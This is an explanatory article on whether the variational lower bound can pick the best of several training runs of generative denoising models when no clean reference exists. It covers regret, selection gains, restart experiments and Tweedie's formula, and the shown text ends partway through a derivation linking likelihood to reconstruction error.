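# Choosing the best training run without ground truth: variational lower bounds and reconstruction quality

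## The choice: several runs, corrupted data and no clean reference

Image denoising recovers a clean picture from a noisy one. Some methods use a generative model, which is a probability model of how a certain kind of data arises. Many denoising networks learn from pairs of clean and noisy pictures, but a generative model can learn from noisy data alone, even from a single noisy photograph. In that case, the model learns the structure that recurs across the photograph and treats the rest as noise.

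Training begins from random values, and different starting values usually lead to different results. Suppose a researcher trains the same model five times on one noisy photograph, as Drefs, Guiraud and Lücke (2020) did with a standard test image in *Evolutionary Variational Optimization of Generative Models*. Each complete training from one random starting point is a run, and each further run of the same model on the same data is a restart. The five runs produce five slightly different pictures. The researcher could keep the picture closest to the original photograph, but here the original is missing and only the noisy photograph and the five fitted models are available. Each fitted model has a final value of the objective that training maximised. In variational training, the method considered here, that objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density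 that the model gives to the observed data. The researcher could keep the run with the highest value, but that run may not give the best picture.

### Where the original does not exist

Researchers have clean originals of test photographs because they add the noise themselves, but in much of science no clean original exists. Tachella and Davies (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, point out that methods that need clean examples suit problems somebody has essentially already solved.

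Black hole imaging is the clearest case of having no clean reference. Astronomers infer the image from sparse radio measurements, and many different images fit the same measurements. In *Discovering Structure From Corruption for Unsupervised Image Reconstruction*, Leong, Gao and colleagues (2023) ask how anyone could specify what such an image should look like without having seen one directly. Physical simulations can stand in for examples, but they assume today's black hole physics, which *When the Prior Is Wrong* (2026) calls "likely incorrect". The 2017 observations of M87\*, the black hole in the galaxy M87, leave open whether its ring is elliptical and whether there is extra emission to the southwest that might be a jet. A wrong assumption could create or erase such details.

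Cleaner images in fluorescence microscopy require more light, which destroys the fluorescent labels, and the resulting reactive oxygen can harm the cell's DNA and proteins, according to *Comparison of deep learning approaches for extreme low-SNR image restoration*. To limit this damage, Minet, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Time-lapse RESOLFT nanoscopy empowered by deep learning*, cut the light dose per frame about tenfold and restored the noisy images, partly with a generative model trained only on noisy images. To check the results, they imaged the same regions of fixed cells at low and high light. Even the high-light reference images contained some noise, and networks trained on slightly worse references produced much blurrier output.

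A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner builds an image from many separate measurements. For a beating heart, it may be impossible to collect a full set at the resolution in space and time that doctors want, according to *Reconstruction techniques for accelerating dynamic cardiovascular magnetic resonance imaging*.

A second noisy measurement of the same scene would help, since one could test a reconstruction from the first against the second. In *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2026) explain that a second measurement is often unavailable too, because scenes change, sensors move, and experimental conditions do not recur.

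### A model with hidden causes

The models here are latent-variable models, which explain the observed data $y$ through unmeasured, or latent, variables $z$. Such a model consists of a prior $p(z)$, which gives the probability of each value of $z$ before the data are seen, and a distribution $p(y \mid z)$, which describes the data that a given value of $z$ produces.

One of the models that Drefs and colleagues trained is binary sparse coding. They first cut the noisy image into small overlapping patches, each of which is one data point. An image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 249 × 249 = 62,001 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The model has a dictionary of, say, 256 small pictures, many of which end up looking like edges or stripes. To produce a patch, it switches each dictionary element on with some small probability, adds up the elements that are on, and adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. The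 latent variable $z$ is the list of 256 on/off switches. The clean patch is $Wz$, where $W$ is the matrix with one dictionary element per column. Training has to find the dictionary, the switching probability and the noise level $\sigma$ from the noisy patches alone. The five runs above used a richer version, spike-and-slab sparse coding, which also gives each active element a continuous strength.

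Fitting means looking for parameters that make the observed patches probable. The probability density of one patch is a sum over every hidden configuration that might have produced it:

$$p(y) = \sum_z p(y, z) = \sum_z p(y \mid z)\,p(z).$$

The log-likelihood of the data is the sum of $\log p(y)$ over all patches. This treats the patches as independent, although overlapping patches are not. With 256 switches, $p(y)$ for each patch is itself a sum of $2^{256}$ terms, about $10^{77}$, which is too many for any computer to evaluate one by one. When the latent variables are continuous, this sum becomes an integral. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) explains that the integral generally has no usable closed form in models built from neural networks.

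Denoising then runs the model backwards. Given a noisy patch, the posterior distribution $p(z \mid y) = p(y,z)/p(y)$ says how probable each hidden configuration is. Each configuration implies a clean patch $Wz$, and the reconstruction is the average of these clean patches, weighted by their posterior probability:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_z p(z \mid y)\, W z.$$

This is the posterior mean. A pixel away from the border lies in 64 patches, so it receives 64 estimates. Drefs and colleagues combine these in a weighted average.

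The mean of the clean signal given the noisy one minimises the expected squared error, a standard result that Tachella and Davies recall. This is a good reason to take the mean rather than, for example, the single most probable patch. The result holds for the true distribution of clean and noisy signals, but a fitted model gives the mean under its own distribution, so that mean is optimal only to the extent that the model is accurate.

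### The lower bound and its slack

The posterior contains $p(y)$, so it is as hard to compute as the likelihood. Variational training works with a simpler distribution $q(z)$ in its place, one for each data point. Kingma and Welling derive what this costs in a few lines. Since $\log p(y)$ does not depend on $z$, averaging it over $q$ changes nothing:

$$\log p(y) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(y,z)}{p(z \mid y)}\right].$$

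Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

$$\log p(y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p(y,z)}{q(z)}\right]}_{\text{lower bound } \mathcal{L}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z \mid y)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid y))}.$$

The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one, a measure of how badly two distributions match. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) states that this divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree almost everywhere. The first part, usually called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), therefore never exceeds the log-likelihood. The gap between them, called the slack, is exactly the KL divergence.

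In a toy example of this identity, a single switch $z$ has $p(y, z{=}0) = 0.03$ and $p(y, z{=}1) = 0.01$. Then $p(y) = 0.04$, the log-likelihood is $\ln 0.04 = -3.22$, and the true posterior gives the two settings 75% and 25%. If $q$ gives each setting 50%, the lower bound is −3.36 and the slack is 0.14. If $q$ puts all its probability on $z{=}0$, the bound drops to $\ln 0.03 = -3.51$ and the slack grows to $-\ln 0.75 = 0.29$.

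Drefs and colleagues use that last kind of approximation on a large scale. For each patch they keep a short list of configurations, 60 in the five-run experiment, and give every other configuration probability zero. The slack for a patch is then minus the logarithm of the total posterior probability of the listed configurations. An evolutionary algorithm improves the lists by flipping switches at random in the listed configurations and keeping the variants with the highest $p(y,z)$. Training alternates between improving the lists and improving the parameters, and the bound never falls.

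Kingma and Welling say that maximising the bound improves both the model and the approximation to its posterior. When the bound rises, its value alone does not show how much of the rise comes from a higher likelihood and how much from a smaller gap between the bound and the likelihood.

Writing $p(y,z)$ as $p(y \mid z)\,p(z)$ shows what makes the bound high:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(y \mid z)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(z)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[-\log q(z)\right].$$

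The term with $p(y \mid z)$ rewards agreement with the measurements. For Gaussian noise and a patch of $D$ pixels it equals

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\lVert y - Wz \rVert^2\right] - \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

so it is high when the active dictionary elements add up to something close to the noisy patch. The term with $p(z)$ rewards explanations that are probable beforehand, which in a sparse model means few active elements. It works against copying the noise, because copying noise takes many elements. The last term is the entropy of $q$, and it rewards keeping several explanations open over committing to one. Leong and colleagues read the terms of their own bound in much the same way. The prior and entropy terms together make up $-\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$, and for this reason textbooks often describe the bound as reconstruction plus regularisation.

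"Reconstruction" is a slightly treacherous word there, since it refers to reproducing the noisy data $y$. The clean patch appears nowhere in the formula.

### Measuring quality when the original is available

The usual measures of quality compare the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the clean image $x$, pixel by pixel. For an image of $n$ pixels the mean squared error is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2,$$

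and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the same information on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For brightness values from 0 to 255,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

An image with heavy Gaussian noise of standard deviation 50 has a mean squared error of about 2,500, so its PSNR is $10 \log_{10}(65{,}025/2{,}500) \approx 14.2$ dB. A reconstruction with a root-mean-square error of 10 has a mean squared error of 100 and a PSNR of about 28.1 dB. Halving the mean squared error adds roughly 3 dB. Tachella and Davies cite a 6 dB gain in accelerated MRI for networks trained on clean data over a hand-designed method, which means about a quarter of the squared error. A difference of 0.1 dB is a change of about 2% in mean squared error.

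Both formulas contain the clean image $x$, so neither can be computed without it. Replacing $x$ with the noisy image does not work, because the noisy image itself would then have an error of zero, while a perfect reconstruction would have an error of about 2,500. The lower bound contains only the noisy data, the fitted parameters and $q$, all of which are available after any run.

People also want more from an image than a high PSNR. Minet and colleagues cared about fine structure, so they measured the apparent width of protein filaments, which averaged 58 nanometres in the high-light reference, 56 after their preferred denoiser and 120 after one that blurred. Most of the evidence on selection, however, is reported as PSNR, in decibels.

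### Three choices that look alike

"Pick the best model" can mean three different things.

One case is choosing among restarts, which share the same model, data and training settings and differ only in their random start and any later randomness. Drefs and colleagues attribute differences in PSNR between such runs mostly to training settling in different optima of the objective.

Another choice is among checkpoints, the states of one model saved at successive moments of a single run. Each checkpoint develops from the one before, so they are not separate attempts. If the algorithm never lowers the bound, choosing by the bound means taking the last checkpoint, and the practical decision is whether to stop earlier.

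The remaining choice is between different models, such as a dictionary of 64 elements or one of 256, plain switches or switches with strengths, and one prior or another. Their likelihoods come from different families of distributions, and the slack in the bound can differ systematically because one model's posterior may be much harder to approximate than another's. Statisticians traditionally compare models by $p(y)$ itself, which Sprunck and colleagues describe as notoriously hard to compute for images. Leong and colleagues use the lower bound instead. Sprunck and colleagues also distinguish ranking several models from checking whether a single model is adequate, which matters in practice because the top-ranked model may still be a bad one.

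Three models with five runs each and twenty checkpoints per run produce 300 candidate pictures from one noisy photograph. A proxy that works for one kind of choice, such as between checkpoints, may fail for another, such as between models, so each kind needs its own evidence.

### Proxy, oracle and regret

A proxy is a score that one can compute and that takes the place of the quality one cares about. The lower bound is a proxy when a researcher uses it to choose a picture. The oracle is the choice that the same researcher would make with the clean reference in hand. Regret is the quality lost by following the proxy instead of the oracle. If candidate $i$ has quality $Q_i$ and the proxy selects candidate $s$, then

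$$\text{regret} = \max_i Q_i - Q_s.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five runs reach 28.1, 28.4, 27.9, 28.6 and 28.3 dB. The oracle selects the fourth. A proxy that selects the second has a regret of 0.2 dB, which is better than the expected regret of 0.34 dB from picking at random. Regret cannot exceed the gap between the best and worst runs, here 0.7 dB, so even a useless proxy does little harm when all the runs are nearly equal. The correlation between proxy and quality does not measure this loss. It can be high because the proxy separates the very poor runs from the rest, even if it ranks the good ones badly.

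Oracle choices also appear in published results. When Drefs and colleagues collected denoising and inpainting scores from the literature, only two methods had averages over several runs. The rest had a single figure per test, which Drefs and colleagues presume was often the best run for methods with random starts. The best run shows what a method can reach, but a user without the original should expect a result nearer the average unless a good proxy is available.

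Computing regret requires a clean reference, so researchers measure it on test images. They add noise to a clean photograph and use the original only to score the choices, not for training. An astronomer who selects a black hole image by a proxy has to assume that the regret measured on photographs, or on simulated black holes, would be similar for the real one.

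## Choosing among restarts of the same model

The final bounds from restarts are on the same scale, so a user can compare them directly. Drefs and colleagues tested whether the run with the highest bound also gives the best image.

### The House experiment

Their test image was "House", a 256 by 256 pixel greyscale photograph. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 and trained a model with 256 dictionary elements on the noisy 8 by 8 patches for 2,000 iterations. They ran the training five times on the same noisy image, with a new initialisation each time. The algorithm is called Evolutionary Expectation Maximization in the 2020 preprint. Drefs and colleagues renamed it Evolutionary Variational Optimization in the 2022 journal version, but the experiment and its numbers stayed the same.

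The model was spike-and-slab sparse coding. With $s_h$ for the switch of dictionary element $W_h$ and $z_h$ for its strength, a noisy patch is the sum

$$y = \sum_h s_h z_h W_h + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Each switch is on with its own probability, and the strengths follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Psi$. Because the strengths vary, one edge-shaped element can represent both faint and sharp edges, whereas binary sparse coding adds each element at one fixed contrast.

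The strengths do not make the search any larger. Once the switches are fixed, everything else in the model is Gaussian, so the algorithm can integrate over the strengths exactly:

$$p(y, s) = p(s)\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(y;\; W_s\mu,\; \sigma^2 I + W_s \Psi W_s^{\top}\right),$$

where $W_s$ is the dictionary with zeros in place of the elements that are off. Only the $2^{256}$ settings of the switches remain, and for these the algorithm uses its list $K_n$ of 60 settings for each patch $y_n$. Cutting the true posterior down to that list and rescaling it to sum to one gives a truncated posterior. The bound then takes a simple form:

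$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_n \log \sum_{s \in K_n} p(y_n, s).$$

Swapping one setting on the list for a new one raises the bound exactly when the new setting has the higher $p(y_n, s)$. In each iteration the algorithm picks six settings from a patch's list, favouring the more probable ones, makes five copies of each, and flips one random switch in every copy. It repeats this once with the altered copies, which gives up to 60 new settings, and then keeps the best 60 of the old and new together. A list of whole settings can also represent that two elements are alternatives to each other. The common shortcut of treating the switches as independent loses this information, and *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) reports that it biases the result. Because the search flips switches at random, two runs on the same image differ in which switches are flipped as well as in their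 starting parameters.

Drefs and colleagues recorded the bound and the PSNR at 17 moments in each run, from the first iteration to the last. PSNR rose with the bound for most of training, then fell slightly near the end while the bound was still rising. They attributed this mainly to an imperfect correlation between PSNR and likelihood. As a result, Run 1 finished with the highest bound, but Run 4 finished with the highest PSNR.

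The final PSNRs were 28.94, 28.95, 28.94, 28.96 and 28.95 dB. If these are in run order, which fits with Run 4 being the best, then a user who chose by the bound would have kept Run 1, which tied with Run 3 for the lowest PSNR.

That user would have lost very little. The regret is 0.02 dB, so the chosen picture has about 0.5% more squared error than the best one ($10^{0.02/10} \approx 1.005$). On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the root-mean-square error is about 9.11 instead of 9.09. Picking a run at random would have given an average regret of 0.012 dB, so choosing by the bound was slightly worse than chance, but these differences are barely larger than the rounding of the published figures. Any of the five runs improves on the noisy image by almost 15 dB.

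### What five runs can establish

The experiment covers one image, one noise level, one realisation of the noise and five runs. If the bound were unrelated to quality among finished runs, choosing by it would miss the best of the five 80% of the time and pick one of the two worst 40% of the time. The House result is therefore quite likely even if the bound is useless for choosing among runs, but it does not rule out a useful bound. With five runs, a measured correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.7 to 0.96. Distinguishing a true correlation of 0.5 from zero with reasonable reliability takes about 30 runs.

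Thirty runs would have taken a lot of computing time. In their denoising experiments on House, Drefs and colleagues used 100 to 640 processor cores, and a single run took 6 to 100 hours.

Drefs and colleagues trained more models for their main benchmarks, with three runs per setting, but they drew new noise for every run. With larger patches and 512 dictionary elements, the three House runs reached 29.88, 29.85 and 29.74 dB. The range of 0.14 dB is seven times that of the five-run experiment, and they think the different noise may explain part of the variation. Someone with a single noisy photograph cannot change the noise between runs.

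New noise also makes the bounds hard to compare, because each is then computed on different data. In an image of 65,536 pixels, the average squared noise varies by about 0.55% from one realisation to the next. For a patch of 64 pixels, this variation alone changes the log-likelihood by about $\tfrac{64}{2} \times 0.0055 \approx 0.18$, even if the model has learned the image equally well each time.

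In an appendix, Drefs and colleagues write that the bound "cannot reliably" identify the run with the best PSNR, but add that they found it "instructive" about PSNR when the noise was held fixed. The evidence for the second remark is the House experiment, in which the bound was instructive about progress during training but still failed to identify the best run.

### Correlation along a run and among finished runs

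Seventeen measurements in each of five runs give 85 pairs of bound and PSNR. Most of the pattern in a plot of these pairs comes from training itself. Both values are low after one iteration, when the model has learned almost nothing, and much higher after a thousand.

A simple model separates this effect from the differences between runs. Let the bound and the quality of run $r$ at time $t$ be

$$S_{r,t} = f(t) + a_r, \qquad Q_{r,t} = g(t) + b_r,$$

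where $f$ and $g$ are learning curves that all runs share, and $a_r$ and $b_r$ are the lasting deviations of one run from those curves. Over all the points together,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S, Q) = \operatorname{Cov}(f, g) + \operatorname{Cov}(a, b).$$

A user choosing among finished runs compares them at the same point in training, when $f$ and $g$ are the same for every run, so only $\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)$ can help with the choice. But the plot mostly reflects $\operatorname{Cov}(f,g)$. Suppose PSNR has a standard deviation of 4 dB along the learning curve and 0.008 dB among finished runs. Differences among runs then contribute $(0.008/4)^2$, or four millionths, as much variance as training does. The correlation over all 85 points would look the same whether the final bounds ranked the runs perfectly, at random or in reverse.

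The correlation can also vanish simply because finished runs are so alike. Imagine that the bound predicts PSNR with a typical error of 0.0075 dB, which would be astonishingly accurate. Over a climb of several decibels nobody would notice such an error. But if the five final bounds are so close together that the predictions differ by only about 0.0025 dB, the correlation among finished runs is

$$\frac{0.0025}{\sqrt{0.0025^2 + 0.0075^2}} \approx 0.32.$$

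The relationship between the bound and quality is the same in both cases, as is the error, and the only difference is that the range of the bound has shrunk.

The bound and PSNR can even be negatively correlated among finished runs. If all restarts follow nearly the same path at different speeds, the fastest run has the highest bound at iteration 2,000 but is also furthest into the last phase, in which PSNR falls. Its PSNR would then tend to be lower than that of the other runs, although the two values rose together for most of training. The result for Run 1 fits this explanation, but five runs are too few to confirm it.

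So a plot of the bound against PSNR over the course of training gives little evidence about whether the bound can be used to choose among restarts. Testing that requires a plot with one point for each finished run, and many more than five runs.

### How much a choice among restarts can gain

A correlation among finished runs is only useful if the runs differ in quality. A standard formula from the statistics of selection combines the two. Let $\sigma_Q$ be the standard deviation of quality among finished runs, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between quality and the score used to choose. If score and quality are jointly normal, the expected quality of a run whose score is $u$ standard deviations above the mean is

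$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid u] = \bar{Q} + \rho\,\sigma_Q\,u.$$

Choosing the run with the highest score among $n$ independent runs means taking the largest of $n$ values of $u$. Write $m_n$ for the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables. The expected gain over a run picked at random is then

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma_Q\,m_n.$$

The oracle has $\rho = 1$ and gains $\sigma_Q m_n$, so the expected regret of choosing by the proxy is $(1-\rho)\,\sigma_Q\,m_n$. Thus $\rho$ is the fraction of the available improvement that choosing by the proxy achieves.

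For five runs, $m_5 \approx 1.16$. The five House runs had a standard deviation of about 0.008 dB, so choosing among them with a perfect score would gain an average of $1.16 \times 0.008 \approx 0.009$ dB. With a score whose correlation is 0.5, the gain would be half of that. If the standard deviation were 1 dB, the same correlation would give a gain of $0.5 \times 1 \times 1.16 = 0.58$ dB, which cuts the squared error by about an eighth.

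| Number of runs | Expected maximum $m_n$ | Gain on House with a perfect score (dB) | Gain with a spread of 1 dB and correlation 0.5 (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.009 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.012 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.015 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.020 | 1.25 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of runs. Going from five runs to ten doubles the computation but increases the gain by only a third. On House, even choosing perfectly among a hundred runs would improve the result by only about 0.02 dB, while larger patches and a larger dictionary raised the average PSNR on the same image by about 1 dB.

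Other published spreads are larger than the one on House but still small. *Direct Evolutionary Optimization of Variational Autoencoders With Binary Latents* (Guiraud, Drefs and Lücke, 2020) replaced the linear dictionary with a small neural network and denoised House at the same noise level. The runs averaged 29.98 dB with a standard deviation of 0.05 dB, and the best reached 30.03 dB. Someone who used the clean original to pick the best run could thus have gained 0.05 dB over the average.

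*Scaling Optimization-Oriented Hypernetworks for Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) gives more recent figures for a different task, in which one network produces the weights of another network that stores an image or a scene. Across five random starts, the standard deviation of PSNR was 0.05 dB for 3D scenes, 0.10 dB for photographs of faces and 0.23 dB for climate data. Picking the best of five runs would raise PSNR by an average of about 0.06, 0.12 and 0.27 dB, respectively, over a random choice.

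Some researchers routinely select among restarts. The experiments in *Analyzing the Sample Complexity of Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Methods* (2023) kept the best of up to three runs for small and medium training sets, to allow for variation between runs. EPLL, one of the published denoisers that Drefs and colleagues compared with their own, used its training objective for model selection. They learned this from its co-developer, Daniel Zoran.

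A user without the clean image cannot measure $\sigma_Q$, but can bound the loss from choosing the worse reconstruction. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square errors of two reconstructions differ by at most the root-mean-square difference between the reconstructions, which can be computed without the clean image. If two reconstructions differ by 1 brightness level and the better one has an error of about 9.1, the worse one has an error of at most 10.1, so choosing it loses at most 0.9 dB. The actual loss is usually far smaller, because two reconstructions can differ in many pixels and still be equally good.

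When that happens, averaging the pictures may be a better idea than choosing one. For $K$ reconstructions $\hat{x}_k$ with average $\bar{x}$,

$$\lVert \bar{x} - x \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert \hat{x}_k - x \rVert^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert \hat{x}_k - \bar{x} \rVert^2.$$

The squared error of the average picture is therefore never larger than the average squared error of the runs, and the improvement equals the runs' mean squared difference from the average picture. If five reconstructions each had an error of 9.1 and typically differed from their average by 1 brightness level, averaging would gain about 0.05 dB. That is small, but it is four times what the oracle could have gained over the average run on House, and averaging requires no proxy.

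### Tests with more restarts

Leong and colleagues later tested a score based on the lower bound, but they used it to choose between different models. The closest larger test of restarts comes from image clustering, which sorts unlabelled images into groups.

The method in *Deep Transformation-Invariant Clustering* (2020) learns a typical image, or prototype, for each group, along with networks that shift, stretch or thicken the prototype to match each picture. The training loss measures how badly the adjusted prototypes match the pixels. Accuracy is the percentage of images placed in the correct group, and only this measure uses the true labels. The experimenters report that having the lowest loss correlates well with high accuracy, so a user can select a run without labels.

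The same work compares the average of ten runs with the run that had the lowest loss. One variant of the method is based on K-means, which assigns each image to its nearest prototype, and another on a Gaussian mixture model. The three data sets below contain handwritten digits: a small set of 1,000 images, a set with random distortions and a set with random colours.

| Data set | Variant | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Accuracy of the lowest-loss run (%) |
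|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 digits | K-means | 79.8 | 6.9 | 90.5 |
| 1,000 digits | Gaussian mixture | 80.8 | 7.2 | 87.1 |
| Distorted digits | K-means | 95.5 | 3.3 | 97.0 |
| Distorted digits | Gaussian mixture | 93.3 | 5.9 | 97.0 |
| Coloured digits | K-means | 96.7 | 0.1 | 96.8 |
| Coloured digits | Gaussian mixture | 96.0 | 0.2 | 95.8 |

Choosing the run with the lowest loss helps a lot when the runs differ widely. On the small data set, an oracle's expected gain for the K-means variant is $1.54 \times 6.9 = 10.6$ percentage points by the formula, and the lowest-loss run gained 10.7. For the Gaussian mixture variant, the lowest-loss run gained 6.3 points of a possible 11.1. On the coloured digits, as on House, the runs are practically equal, so the choice makes no real difference.

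A large spread between runs does not guarantee that the lowest-loss run is a good choice. In experiments that removed or rearranged parts of the method, choosing by loss helped in one case and hurt in another. With the transformations in an unfavourable order, ten runs averaged 27.5%, so most had failed, but the lowest-loss run reached 97.0%. Without the most flexible transformation, the average was 90.0% and the lowest-loss run reached only 82.5%. Each result comes from a single choice among ten runs, so neither is a good estimate of how often the lowest-loss run is a good choice.

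Correlations measured elsewhere vary just as much. *The Pursuit of Human Labeling* (2023) describes HUME, a method that searches for the categories people would use, without using any labels itself. Among the labelings it considered, the correlation between its objective and the distance from the human labels was 0.9 on the photographs in STL-10 and 0.47 on a harder set, CIFAR-100-20. Under the selection formula, choosing by the objective would deliver 90% of the possible gain on STL-10 and less than half on CIFAR-100-20.

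A single correlation can also hide that a score predicts quality better in some parts of its range than in others. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) maps the internal representation of one neural network onto that of another and measures quality by the accuracy of a hybrid network built from parts of both. The trials differed slightly in their settings, so they were not pure restarts. One form of the objective correlated strongly with accuracy among the high-scoring trials. For other forms, a high value was necessary for high accuracy but not sufficient. With those forms, a user can safely discard the low-scoring runs but cannot tell which of the remaining ones is best.

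This also fits the clustering results, where choosing by the loss helped most when most runs had failed. The five House runs ended within 0.02 dB of each other, so there were no failed runs to discard, and the bound could only be used to rank nearly equal ones.

The normal distribution poorly describes runs that fall into a few distinct groups. Under the formula, the best of $n$ runs keeps improving as $n$ grows, but once one run has found the best solution, more restarts add nothing. *An Algebraic Approach to Constrained K-means Clustering* (2026) reports hardly any change in accuracy on one data set when the number of random starts increased from 100 to 2,000, although $m_n$ rises from 2.5 to 3.4. This is probably because the problem had few local optima and 100 starts were enough to find the best one.

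The number of restarts needed depends on how rare the good solution is. If a fraction $p$ of runs finds it, the probability that at least one of $n$ runs does is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Users rarely know $p$. According to *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), researchers commonly run the k-means++ clustering algorithm many times and keep the result with the lowest objective, but they tend to settle on 50 or 100 restarts without justification. A few restarts are enough when clusters overlap heavily, but even a large number may fail when clusters are well separated.

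Code-breaking is an extreme case of a problem that needs many restarts. In *Decipherment with a Million Random Restarts*, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein (2013) trained simple probabilistic models to crack homophonic ciphers, in which several symbols can stand for the same letter. The models almost completely failed with a few random restarts but reached high accuracy with a very large number. If one run in a thousand succeeds, five restarts have a 0.5% chance of including a success, and about 3,000 have a 95% chance. The extra restarts are worth the compute in such a problem, and the score only has to separate a rare success from thousands of failures.

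## Why a higher bound can mean a better reconstruction, and when it cannot

In the House experiment, the bound and PSNR rose together for most of each run, even though the bound is computed without the clean image. For Gaussian noise of known variance, an exact formula connects the likelihood of the noisy data to the squared error of the reconstruction. This formula explains why likelihood and reconstruction quality usually improve together, and how a model with a higher likelihood can still give a worse reconstruction.

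The argument goes from the bound to the likelihood, then to the density of the noisy data, the posterior mean, and finally the squared error, and each step holds only under its own condition.

### From the bound to the density of the noisy data

Let runs $A$ and $B$ have log-likelihoods $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ and slacks $k_A$ and $k_B$. Their bounds differ by

$$\mathcal{L}_A - \mathcal{L}_B = (\ell_A - \ell_B) - (k_A - k_B).$$

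The bound therefore ranks the runs in the same order as the likelihood when their slacks differ by less than their log-likelihoods do. Leong and colleagues justify the bound as a selection criterion by assuming that the slack is close to zero. Equal slacks would also suffice, and they are more plausible among restarts of the same model than between different models.

The next step concerns the true density of the noisy data, $p_*(y)$, which nobody knows. On fresh noisy data, a model with density $p(y)$ has the expected log-likelihood

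$$\mathbb{E}_{p_*}[\log p(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{p_*}[\log p_*(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(p_* \,\|\, p).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every model, so a higher expected log-likelihood always means a smaller divergence from the truth. This divergence, the likelihood shortfall, is separate from the slack, which compares two distributions over the hidden variables.

However, training uses only one set of noisy patches, and a flexible model can raise their likelihood by fitting their noise. A higher likelihood therefore indicates a better density estimate only if there is enough data to keep this effect small, or at least similar across the candidates.

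### From the density to the clean picture

Suppose now that $y = x + \varepsilon$, where the noise is Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$ in every pixel. The density of the noisy data is an average of Gaussian bumps, one around each possible clean signal:

$$p(y) = \int \mathcal{N}(y;\, x,\, \sigma^2 I)\, p(x)\, dx.$$

Differentiating a bump with respect to $y$ multiplies it by $(x-y)/\sigma^2$. Dividing the result by $p(y)$ turns the integral into an average over the posterior, so $\nabla \log p(y) = (\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y)/\sigma^2$, or

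$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] = y + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(y).$$

This is Tweedie's formula, which Robbins first reported in 1956, according to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). The formula moves the noisy patch along the gradient, towards more common values of $y$. The right-hand side does not contain the clean signal, so a model's distribution of noisy patches determines its denoised picture when the noise variance is known.

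The formula applies both to the true density, giving the best possible estimate $\hat{x}_*$, and to the model's density, giving $\hat{x}$. The two estimates differ by $\sigma^2$ times the difference between the gradients. The remaining error of the best estimate, $x - \hat{x}_*$, is uncorrelated with anything computed from $y$, so the squared errors simply add:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}_* \rVert^2 + \sigma^4\, F(p_* \,\|\, p),$$

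$$F(p_* \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{p_*}\lVert \nabla \log p_*(y) - \nabla \log p(y) \rVert^2.$$

The first term is error that no denoiser can avoid. The second is the model's excess squared error, and $F$ is called the Fisher divergence. *Stein's unbiased risk estimate and Hyvärinen's score matching* (Ghosh, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2025) gives this relation for empirical Bayes, the branch of statistics where the prior is estimated from the noisy observations.

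### The likelihood adds up errors at many noise levels

The likelihood depends on how far apart the two densities are, while the squared error depends on how far apart their gradients are. Lyu (2012), in *Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching*, links these distances by adding more noise. Let $p_{*,t}$ and $p_t$ be the true and modelled densities of the noisy data when the total noise variance is $t$. Then

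$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{*,t} \,\|\, p_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, F(p_{*,t} \,\|\, p_t).$$

The proof starts from the fact that Gaussian noise spreads a density as heat spreads through a material, $\partial p_t/\partial t = \tfrac12 \Delta p_t$, where $\Delta$ is the sum of second derivatives. Integration by parts then completes the proof, provided the densities are smooth and decay fast enough. A flat $p_t$ gives de Bruijn's identity, an older result that the entropy of the noisy data grows with the noise variance at a rate equal to half the data's Fisher information, $J = \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla \log p_*\rVert^2$.

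With more and more noise, the two densities become indistinguishable and the divergence between them goes to zero. Adding up the changes from the actual noise variance $\sigma^2$ upwards therefore recovers the whole shortfall:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_* \,\|\, p) = \frac12 \int_{\sigma^2}^{\infty} F(p_{*,t} \,\|\, p_t)\, dt.$$

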